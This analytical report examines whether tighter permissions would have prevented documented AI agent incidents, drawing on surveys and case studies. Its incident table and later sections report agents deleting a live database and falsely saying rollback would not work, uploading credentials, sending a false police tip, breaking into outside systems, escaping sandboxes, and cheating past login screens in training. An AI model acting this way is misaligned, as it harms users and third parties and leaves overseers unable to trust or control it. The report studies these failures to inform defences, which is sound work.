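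*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents thought limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when Illumio asked for their two main controls, only 25% named an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than named guardrails built into the AI, containment outside it or human oversight. Since each person could name only two controls, more companies may write such definitions without treating them as a main defense.

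Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that "it's hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do". He added that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful, so companies plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, but rarely do. This explanation is plausible, and it combines two separate problems, not knowing enough to specify an agent's permissions and lacking the discipline to tighten them later.

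Strict rules can also fail if they take too long to apply. Amazon Web Services (AWS) interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations in 23 industries for its *Reimagine 2026* report. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes companies whose approval process was designed for six-month projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and the company then has agents its security staff don't know about.

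Bradesco, a bank in the report, sorts projects before they start by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a set of controls, so low-risk projects don't have to wait for the same review as high-risk ones.

AWS recommends treating a new agent like an employee on probation. People approve its actions at first, and the company gives it more freedom as it proves reliable, but can withdraw that freedom later. This lets the company learn what access the agent needs before finalizing its permissions. However, a good record covers only the situations that came up during the trial, and a model upgrade can suddenly change the agent's behavior, as Clinton's team discovered. AWS also recommends setting security limits outside the agent.

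### The rules people write for themselves

Executives may not know how their staff use agents day to day. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. According to usage data published by Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule for the shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer, by June 2026.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. Permission to run any Python program is almost as broad as permission to run any command, because the program can delete files or start other programs. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users who have given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell is either 48% or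 24%.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. Some of these may run on disposable machines with no credentials or valuable data, where skipping the prompts is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately. It published the figures to support its switch to auto mode, which ignores the broadest rules and sends the commands they cover to the classifier.

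A broad rule doesn't show why someone wrote it. They might sensibly have chosen it because they couldn't predict which commands a task would need, or they might have been tired of clicking "allow", which seems likely when users approve 97% of prompts.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they decide what to let an agent do. Their answers depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fit the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. A developer might let an agent run Python to clean up a spreadsheet on a laptop but not on the server that handles payments. A standing rule for Python omits most of that context. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, and want permission systems to distinguish what an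 agent is allowed to do from what its user intended.

People also avoid setting permissions in advance, even when it is easy to do. In Yan's experiment, most of the volunteers' standing rules told the agent to ask first. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, of which a person approved 133 at the time and 15 ran automatically.

### Narrowing the job

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from outside the security industry. The researchers work mainly at universities, with some at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Several technology companies supported the work with gifts. The researchers surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems and interviewed the teams behind 20.

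Sixteen of those 20 teams had defined the sequence of work in advance. One agent, for example, helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each step but can't change the plan. In the larger survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

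Teams restricted access as well. One team's agent investigates technical faults and can read production systems but not change them, so it writes bug reports for engineers. It uses a simplified interface that hides the details of those systems. Another team copies each user's permissions to the agent working for them. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore freely. That agent worked in a sandbox, and its changes had to pass strict tests before reaching production.

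These companies have partly avoided having to define least privilege for unknown steps by making the steps known in advance. An administrator can work out what access the insurance agent needs at each of its three stages. This leaves the agent less room for judgment, and Pan and colleagues say that organizations deliberately give up some capability in return for control. The teams they interviewed did this mainly for reliability. They put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, and got much of their security as a side effect of keeping agents simple.

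The study probably overrepresents careful teams, because the researchers found many participants through their own contacts and looked for deployments that worked. It also ended in November 2025, and agents have since gained more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that by February 2026, the longest Claude Code sessions ran for over 45 minutes without stopping, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Illumio's 70% figure is consistent with this.

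### Poor implementation or poor fit?

One explanation for the high incident rates is that companies haven't applied zero trust properly. Another is that zero trust doesn't fit open-ended work, because nobody can specify the right access in advance or write a rule that identifies the right action.

Some of the failures are plainly poor implementation. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. A company can give each agent its own account and cancel the credentials of an abandoned pilot without predicting what an agent will do. The security company Tenable examined its customers' cloud systems directly and found that 18% of organizations had roles with excessive permissions that AWS's AI services could take on. That is much lower than the two-thirds in EMA's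 survey, but it covers only one kind of access on one company's cloud.

EMA's finding on least privilege is harder to interpret. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the report, told Mascellino that the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced", which suggests that companies know what to do and haven't done it. But a company might also grant broad access because it bought the agent for work it couldn't describe in advance. The low rate would then reflect how poorly least privilege suits such work.

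The strongest evidence for poor implementation comes from a December 2025 survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Teleport, which sells access controls, commissioned the survey. It found that 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI had an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the access each task needed (Teleport, 2026). In the same survey, 70% said their AI had more access than a person in the same role. If those are the over-privileged organizations, the other group contains about 60, of which roughly ten had an incident. The true incident rate among organizations that limit access this way could then be between about 9% and 28%, still far below 76%.

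But the two groups may use AI for different work. Suppose permissions made no difference, and incidents occurred at 10% of organizations that used AI for fixed tasks and 85% of those that used it for open-ended tasks. If 9% of the least-privilege group and 88% of the over-privileged group did open-ended work, their incident rates would be 17% and 76%, the same as Teleport's. The two groups' work is unlikely to differ that much, so tighter access probably explains part of the gap, though perhaps much less than Teleport suggests.

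Teleport found that organizations confident about their AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. In *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) suggests that the confident organizations are more likely to have deployed complex workflows. Complex workflows also tend to need broader access, so they could raise the incident rate among over-privileged organizations too. Pitts adds that the 59% of organizations reporting an incident include 24% that only suspected one. An organization that has just had an incident may also be more likely to decide in hindsight that its AI had too much access.

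Other results suggest that permissions are only part of the problem. Lagonsin reports that the most common problem in Illumio's survey, seen by 35% of respondents, was AI making a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. 26% had seen AI connect to a system without approval, and 24% had seen it reach data it shouldn't have. Tighter permissions wouldn't stop an agent from giving bad advice, although they do leave a person to decide whether to follow it. The leaders in Teleport's survey named "confidently wrong" configurations as their top concern, ahead of leaked passwords and keys.

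Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 68% of organizations review their agents' permissions and 65% had at least one agent incident in the past year, so at least 33% must be in both groups. This doesn't show that least privilege fails, because an organization can review permissions without enforcing limits on them.

### Two meanings of "out of scope"

A company could truthfully answer yes to EMA's question whether or not least privilege would have prevented the event. Suppose the online shop's operations agent, while investigating the slow checkout, opens the staff salary records because someone gave it an overly broad role. Least privilege would have prevented this. On another night, the agent restarts checkout and erases 300 paid orders. Even perfect least privilege would have allowed the restart, because the agent needs that permission for its ordinary work.

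The Cloud Security Alliance groups several things under "scope violations", including excessive permissions, exposed data and actions taken without approval. Access needs to be distinguished from authorization. OpenAI notes in its guide for businesses that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorizing everything the agent might do there.

Even with a precise question, EMA would need to break down its results by type of company. About 66 of its 202 respondents provisioned least privilege, and about 71 reported no known out-of-scope action. Based on the published totals, all 66 could be among the 71, in which case least privilege worked every time, or among the 131 that had trouble, in which case it never worked.

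### Measuring the difference

A useful study would compare incident rates for fixed and open-ended tasks at companies that enforce least privilege. The table uses invented figures to show what each explanation predicts.

| Access | Incidents per 1,000 fixed tasks | Incidents per 1,000 open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 | 40 |
| Least privilege, if poor implementation is the main problem | 2 | 8 |
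| Least privilege, if poor fit is the main problem | 2 | 35 |

The study would also have to count completed tasks, since an agent that can't do anything causes few incidents. If least privilege cut incidents in open-ended tasks from 40 to 8 but also cut completed tasks from 900 to 200, incidents per 100 completed tasks would barely change, from 4.4 to 4. That would suggest least privilege fits these tasks poorly, even though the number of incidents fell sharply.

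Companies that enforce least privilege probably differ from others in many ways, such as having better engineers, so a difference in their incident rates may not be due to permissions. A fairer test would be for one company to randomly assign tighter permissions to some of its agents while giving all of them the same mix of tasks. Teleport's incident rates by industry don't account for differences in tasks, because a bank may use one agent to process identical forms and another to investigate fraud.

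Someone would then have to decide whether each incident involved access that the task needed. *Aletheia* (2026) suggests a way to do this. It removes the permissions requested in a coding agent's rule files one at a time and reruns the same task. If the task still succeeds, the agent probably didn't need that permission. In tests, *Aletheia* caught all 314 malicious rule files and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file.

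Using test tasks to find which permissions an agent needs works best when the agent's task is specific and repeatable. If an agent needs a permission in only 5% of its tasks, there is a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen test tasks will need it (0.95^10). The test would then mark the permission as unnecessary, and the agent couldn't finish the first task that required it.

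## Would tighter permissions have prevented the known incidents?

Company surveys rarely distinguish access that an agent didn't need from needed access that it misused. Some individual incidents are documented in enough detail to tell the two apart. For each one, we can ask whether permissions that still allowed the task would have stopped the harm.

If narrower permissions would have prevented the incident and still allowed the task, the agent had access it didn't need. If any permissions broad enough for the task would also have allowed the harm, the agent needed the access and used it badly. If the agent reached something its permissions already ruled out, enforcement failed, and stricter permissions would not have helped unless enforcement also improved.

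An incident should count as preventable by tighter permissions only if an administrator could have written those permissions beforehand. After any accident, somebody can propose a rule against that exact action, so without this condition every incident would look like a case of unnecessary access. An administrator could have written a rule in advance to keep coding agents away from live customer data, but not one against restarting checkout on a particular Thursday.

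| Incident | Result of the test | What a tighter limit would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a live database (July 2025) | Unnecessary access | Kept the agent on a separate development database |
| An AWS service failed after the Kiro agent changed it (December 2025) | Unnecessary access (doubtful) | Blocked the deletion, if the repair could work without one |
| Claude uploaded an engineer's login token | Unnecessary access | Kept the token out of the agent's reach |
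| Claude tried to alter a production database | Unnecessary access (doubtful) | Blocked the change, unless the engineer wanted it |
| Claude deleted shared branches of code | Needed but badly used (doubtful) | Blocked some legitimate cleanups too |
| Claude tried to publish an internal report | Unnecessary access | Blocked posts to public sites |
| Claude tried to kill processes across a computing cluster | Needed but badly used (doubtful) | Capped the damage, but perhaps also blocked real repairs |
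| Claude reached for full administrative control | Unnecessary access | Limited which roles the agent could grant |
| Claude sent police a false tip (July 2026) | Unnecessary access (doubtful) | Confined the test to saved copies of webpages |
| Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server | Needed but badly used (doubtful) | Little, because the task involved that server |
| Claude affected real organizations during a UK government test | Unnecessary access (doubtful) | Cut the test off from the internet |
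| Claude got around limits in its web tool | Boundary failed | Nothing without better enforcement |
| OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment (disclosed July 2026) | Boundary failed | Nothing without better enforcement |

Tighter permissions would clearly have stopped four of these 13 incidents and may well have stopped another four. None is a clear case of an agent needing its access and using it badly, partly because the published accounts often leave out what the user asked for.

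### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the code. The agent deleted the live database. According to SFist (2025), it also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The freeze and the instruction were only text. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that an agent in development should never be able to delete production data, and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said this would prevent such deletions "categorically". An agent can write and test an application using a copy of the data, so its access to the production database is the clearest case of unnecessary access in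 the table. Engineers were keeping development separate from production long before AI agents existed.

Separate databases wouldn't have fixed everything that went wrong, because permissions can limit what an agent does to a database but can't make it give its user an accurate account afterward. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025). A more trusting customer might have given up and lost the data for good. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent also fabricated data to cover up its error.

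The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated the word. A language model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but a separate database would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause was.

### Kiro and Amazon's reply

The AWS case is harder to classify because the two sides disagree about what happened. The Financial Times reported that an AWS service was disrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem on its own. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's account. The AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes.

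Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the disruption. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or a manual change. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

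If Amazon is right about the role, the access was unnecessary, and ordinary least privilege would have prevented the outage. But by the newspaper's account, the outage also depended on the agent's choice to delete the system. A conventional tool with the same role would have deleted it only if someone had told it to.

GeekWire notes that much of the coverage treated the outage as a test of who or what is to blame, but that is a separate question from whether tighter permissions would have prevented it. Amazon can be fully responsible for a badly configured access role even if the agent also made a bad decision.

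As one of its remedies, Amazon now requires a second person to review production access, which adds to the doubt about whether tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. If a narrower role were enough for every repair, Amazon could have just corrected the role. The new review suggests that some repairs need dangerous permissions and that someone has to judge when to use them, though it may also just be a sensible extra precaution.

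The evidence that would settle the matter isn't public. Amazon never released its internal report, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the settings.

### What Anthropic's log contains

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior, and its description of auto mode gives three examples: an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database.

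The token case is the easiest to classify, because if a proxy had held the token, as in Claude Cowork, the agent would have had no token to upload. The production database case resembles Replit's, unless the engineer wanted to change production.

The case of the deleted branches is more difficult. Anthropic describes a similar one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent chose a group of branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. An administrator could forbid agents to delete anything on the shared server, but a user who did want those branches gone would then have to delete them by hand. Whether the rule would block the task depends on which branches the user meant, and only the user knew that.

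The same mistake can also fall into different classes depending on details unrelated to the agent's reasoning. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the computing job with the most similar name. A rule limiting the agent to its user's own jobs would have prevented the mistake if that job belonged to a colleague, but not if the user had two jobs with similar names.

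Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by cause instead. The agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, follow an attacker's planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said it didn't currently see the last of these in practice. The cause alone isn't enough to tell whether tighter permissions would have helped. An overeager agent that uses a password it found has too much access, but one that deletes the wrong branch may have only the access it needs.

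### Three actions that the classifier stopped

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it described three harmful actions that the classifier had blocked inside the company. In the first, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. A block on posting to public sites would also have stopped this, and Claude could still have used the internal drive.

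Anthropic has moved its classifier closer to a fixed rule for such cases. The classifier's instructions now include a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, and it checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there. But a model still has to recognize what the agent is sending.

In another case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role that grants full administrative control of the cloud account. Because the user had specified read-only access, an administrator could have let the agent grant only roles from an approved list of read-only roles. An agent that can grant any role effectively has every permission in the account. Saltzer and Schroeder's method of checking who can change whose access would have revealed this before Claude acted.

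The third action might have done the most damage. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. Limiting Claude to stopping jobs it had started, or to 20 pods at a time, would have prevented nearly all of this. But an agent that maintains a cluster may sometimes need to clear thousands of other people's stuck processes. Anthropic doesn't say what the user wanted or whose jobs were at risk, so it's unclear whether these limits would also have blocked legitimate work.

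Fixed rules would have blocked two of these three actions, the public post and the administrative role, every time and without any judgment. The classifier sometimes makes errors, but it can block such actions without anyone having to think of those particular rules first. Anthropic picked the three examples to promote its product, so they don't show how often a simple rule could replace the classifier.

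### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

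The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On July 18 it visited PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about killings. It submitted an invented tip saying that it might have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

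Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

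The site marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police still objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

A ban on submitting forms would have prevented this, but websites also use forms for searches, bookings and price quotes. Without them an agent can do little more than read. A narrower rule would block POST requests, which browsers normally use to send information, but allow GET requests, which they normally use to fetch pages. This would probably have stopped the tip while still allowing most reading and many searches. It's a good rule for an agent that only does research, but it would prevent an agent from booking a hotel room.

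Blocking police and government websites would also have stopped the tip. It would have covered another case in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), where a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping just before submission. But the next random page might belong to a hospital or a charity that searches for missing people, and the block wouldn't cover those. It would also prevent an agent from renewing a parking permit, which many people would like it to do for them.

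People presumably want a rule that an agent shouldn't tell anyone something false that they might act on. A monitor can't enforce this from the request alone, because nothing in the request marks a statement as false. False content is also often harmless. For example, an agent testing a hotel site might search for a room for two invented guests and only get back a list of prices. The invented tip was dangerous because a detective might have spent time on it or suspected the wrong person.

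A rule based on the source of the information looks more promising. An agent could enter a factual claim into a form only if its user had supplied the claim, though searches would be exempt. Systems such as CaMeL already track the source of each value. Under this rule, a real witness could use an agent to send a tip, but Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have sent one, because it had no witness to quote. If a witness talked for ten minutes and the agent wrote three sentences, a model would still have to judge whether the summary was faithful.

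The test that produced the false tip had no user who wanted anything submitted, so it could probably have used a simpler solution, such as saved copies of webpages, where submitted forms reach no one. Its live internet access was therefore probably unnecessary, although saved pages make less realistic practice material. An ordinary web assistant would need that access. Anthropic has since moved some of its public evaluations offline and turned off live internet access for all its internal ones until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

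The university case has no such simple remedy. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on the university's website for a scientific analysis. When it couldn't reach the tool, it exploited a flaw in the server to run commands there. A list of approved addresses wouldn't have helped, since the task required the agent to contact that server. The university's own boundary also failed, so the incident could reasonably go in either class.

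### When the boundary fails

In other cases the policy was already strict enough. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI agent then breached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An isolated environment is meant to keep a model away from outside systems, so another written rule against reaching them would have added nothing.

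A boundary can also be missing without anyone realizing it. Claude models intruded on four outside organizations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

Setup mistakes may be more common than escapes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent tests run inside the company's own sandbox software. The review found that models had made use of various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise beyond the sandbox. It found no case where a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems. This is one company's search of its own records, but it suggests that checking the configuration deserves at least as much attention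 as strengthening the sandbox.

Sometimes people give a model outside access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

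The data was on a simulated network, and AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard, so the model probably didn't need it. This isn't certain, because real attackers can look things up online, and a test without the internet may underestimate what a model can do. The model also had internet access in the other 34 runs and took no unsanctioned actions in them. The access made the harm possible, but whether it happened depended on what the model did in each run.

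The strength of a boundary also depends on the model inside it. A more capable model may find a way out that an older one missed, so a company can't assume a sandbox that held last year's agent will hold this year's. Clinton's team saw a mild version of this when an upgraded model used Slack in a way its predecessor hadn't.

Layered defenses help less than they seem to when a single model upgrade weakens every layer. Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers, and each fails 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both fail in one attempt in 10,000. If a more capable model raises each failure rate to 30%, both fail in 9% of attempts, which is 900 times as often. Companies therefore need to retest their boundaries with each new model and keep their most valuable systems on networks that have no connection to the agent's machine.

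### What the public record leaves out

The proportions in the table don't apply to agents in general, because few incidents are public and nearly all of those are failures. When a narrow role stops an agent from deleting a database, the agent gets an error message and nobody reports it. Anthropic's three blocked actions are a rare exception, and they became public through a product announcement.

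Many failures probably also stay hidden. The AWS outage became public because people spoke to a newspaper. Philadelphia's police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had taken 72 days to find it. Rep. Casar's office points out in a letter to Anthropic that the company didn't begin searching its cybersecurity tests for intrusions until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when the earliest intrusion then known was about three months old.

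That first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Few companies could do the same, since many in Illumio's survey couldn't audit every action their agents took.

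A problem is probably hardest to notice when an agent makes bad use of access it needs. If an agent deletes a database it should not have been able to open, the permissions are an obvious explanation. But if the online shop's agent makes an approved change and the database goes down, the logs show an authorized change followed by an outage. The engineers may fix it the next morning without reporting it as an AI incident.

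An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions with access they don't need and another 1,000 with access they do need. Tight permissions stop 400 of the first group, and none of those 400 appear in the record. The public hears about 5% of the remaining 600, which is 30 incidents, but only 1% of the second group, which is 10. Unneeded access then appears to cause three times as many incidents as needed access, when it causes fewer (600 against 1,000).

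A company can get a better estimate from its own logs, because it can find out what each user asked for. It would need to sort both the harmful actions and the ones its controls blocked by whether the task required that access. If the task required it for most of the harmful actions, tightening permissions further will mainly stop agents from finishing their work.

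## Does alignment change how an agent uses its access?

A company that can't tighten an agent's permissions without blocking useful work could try a different model. Testing whether that helps requires giving several models the same access and comparing what they do with it. Anthropic ran several such comparisons after discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

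### Four intrusions

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but did not limit where they could look for the flag. However, a setup mistake had left the exercise machines connected to the internet.

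| Model | What stalled the exercise | What the model did on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It needed a way to get its code onto the target | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and used a password leaked by one of the 15 outside machines that installed it |
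| An internal research model | Its target shut down midway | Broke into a neighboring system, then stopped after recognizing a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Tried repeatedly to quit, found that the quit command didn't work, and took over a stranger's machine |

The four models had much the same access, and only the research model broke off an attack because its target was real. But each exercise went wrong in a different way, so the incidents alone can't show which model is safest.

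### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had given the models false information about their surroundings, the exercise required them to attack something, and designers of such exercises often make the targets look realistic. A model that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise can harm it without being willing to harm a real company.

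By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic now says it initially relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its own run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. At one point it noted that PyPI's bot protection seemed like the real internet. In the next step it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then decided the internet was probably simulated.

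Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, and edited the previous tool result to make the internet look more real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. This is good evidence of recklessness, because the model's behavior hardly changed even as its doubts increased.

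Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays that all gave it the same access, it interacted with the company's site 69% of the time. Proof that the company was real barely changed that rate, but a banner on the site forbidding access cut it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

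Instructions like that note are easy to add, but their effect can fade. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction given only at the start might have had little influence by the end.

The operational failure is still just as important. Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do.

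### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic pointed to the research model as a hopeful sign because it was the newest of the three models then known to be involved and had stopped without being told to. The September replays make that stop look more like luck. When replayed from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

If the model had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

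Changing the model's reasoning had a much larger effect. When Anthropic began that reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model stopped every time. When the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns in every replay that started from the moment its target disappeared. The early Opus 4.6 had looked for a way to do this, so a working quit command might have prevented some of the harm, even though it wouldn't have restricted access.

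### The same exercise with different models

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested eight models in them. In one, the models could get the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. Severely harmful actions included breaking into a third party's system, publishing a malicious package and deceiving a person. In another set of tests, the models had ordinary software tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

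| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column is based on 150 runs, so the small difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance. The gap between them and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on Anthropic's hacking tests, so a lack of skill doesn't explain its lower rate either.

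Newer models aren't consistently safer, though. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did better than the much newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the capture-the-flag exercise but far worse in the sandbox tests, so a company can't judge a model's restraint from a single score.

In every harmful run, the model had also expressed a correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models reached that conclusion less often, and were less likely to do serious harm when they did. In an invented example, a model that thinks an exercise is fake in 90% of runs, and does harm in 90% of those, does harm in 81% of all runs. Reducing the two figures to 60% and 55% lowers the overall rate to 33%. The drop in the first figure reflects better perception and the drop in the second reflects more restraint, but the published rates don't separate the two.

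Anthropic also trained the models months apart on different mixtures of tasks, and the AI auditor that ran the simulations adapted its approach to provoke bad behavior. The table is therefore strong evidence that the choice of model matters, but weaker evidence about why it matters.

In a more controlled comparison, Anthropic deliberately made a version of Opus 4.8 worse by giving it extra training on 80 flawed practice tasks that a model could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, this version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary models did so, including the ordinary Opus 4.8. The access was the same and the underlying model was nearly the same, so the extra training very probably caused the difference.

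### Training an agent to stop

Developers teach much of this behavior through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a score, so a flawed task can teach the wrong behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes computer tasks that opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. The scoring favored runs in which the model guessed common passwords or created new access keys.

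In a follow-up test using different tasks, every released Claude model that Anthropic tried looked for a way past the login screen in 100% of runs. Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of runs, for example by tampering with the test machine. These results weaken the hope that an agent will treat an access barrier as a reason to stop. Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use practice tasks rewarded cheating or left an opportunity for it, and it removed those tasks from future training until it could fix them.

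Developers can instead train an agent to stay within its task. Anthropic takes an ordinary practice task, makes it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. The same approach could teach an agent to prefer reversible steps. For instance, the shop's operations agent might practice on faults with two working repairs and score well only when it chose the one an engineer could undo.

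Teaching an agent to ask when it is unsure is harder, because people dislike unnecessary questions. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on a few of these impossible tasks, and another without them that also lost points for asking needless questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though its alignment scores were slightly worse. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad behavior.

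A later experiment supports this. Starting from a partly trained Mythos 5, Anthropic continued training one copy with a wider range of alignment tasks and compared it with the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the partly trained model averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the copy 2.8. The experiment measured how the models reasoned in 12 invented scenarios, so it doesn't show how much real damage the extra training would have prevented.

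The wording of instructions also matters. Anthropic advises outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that discovers a connection can dismiss the claim that it has none as a mistake or part of a simulation, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies.

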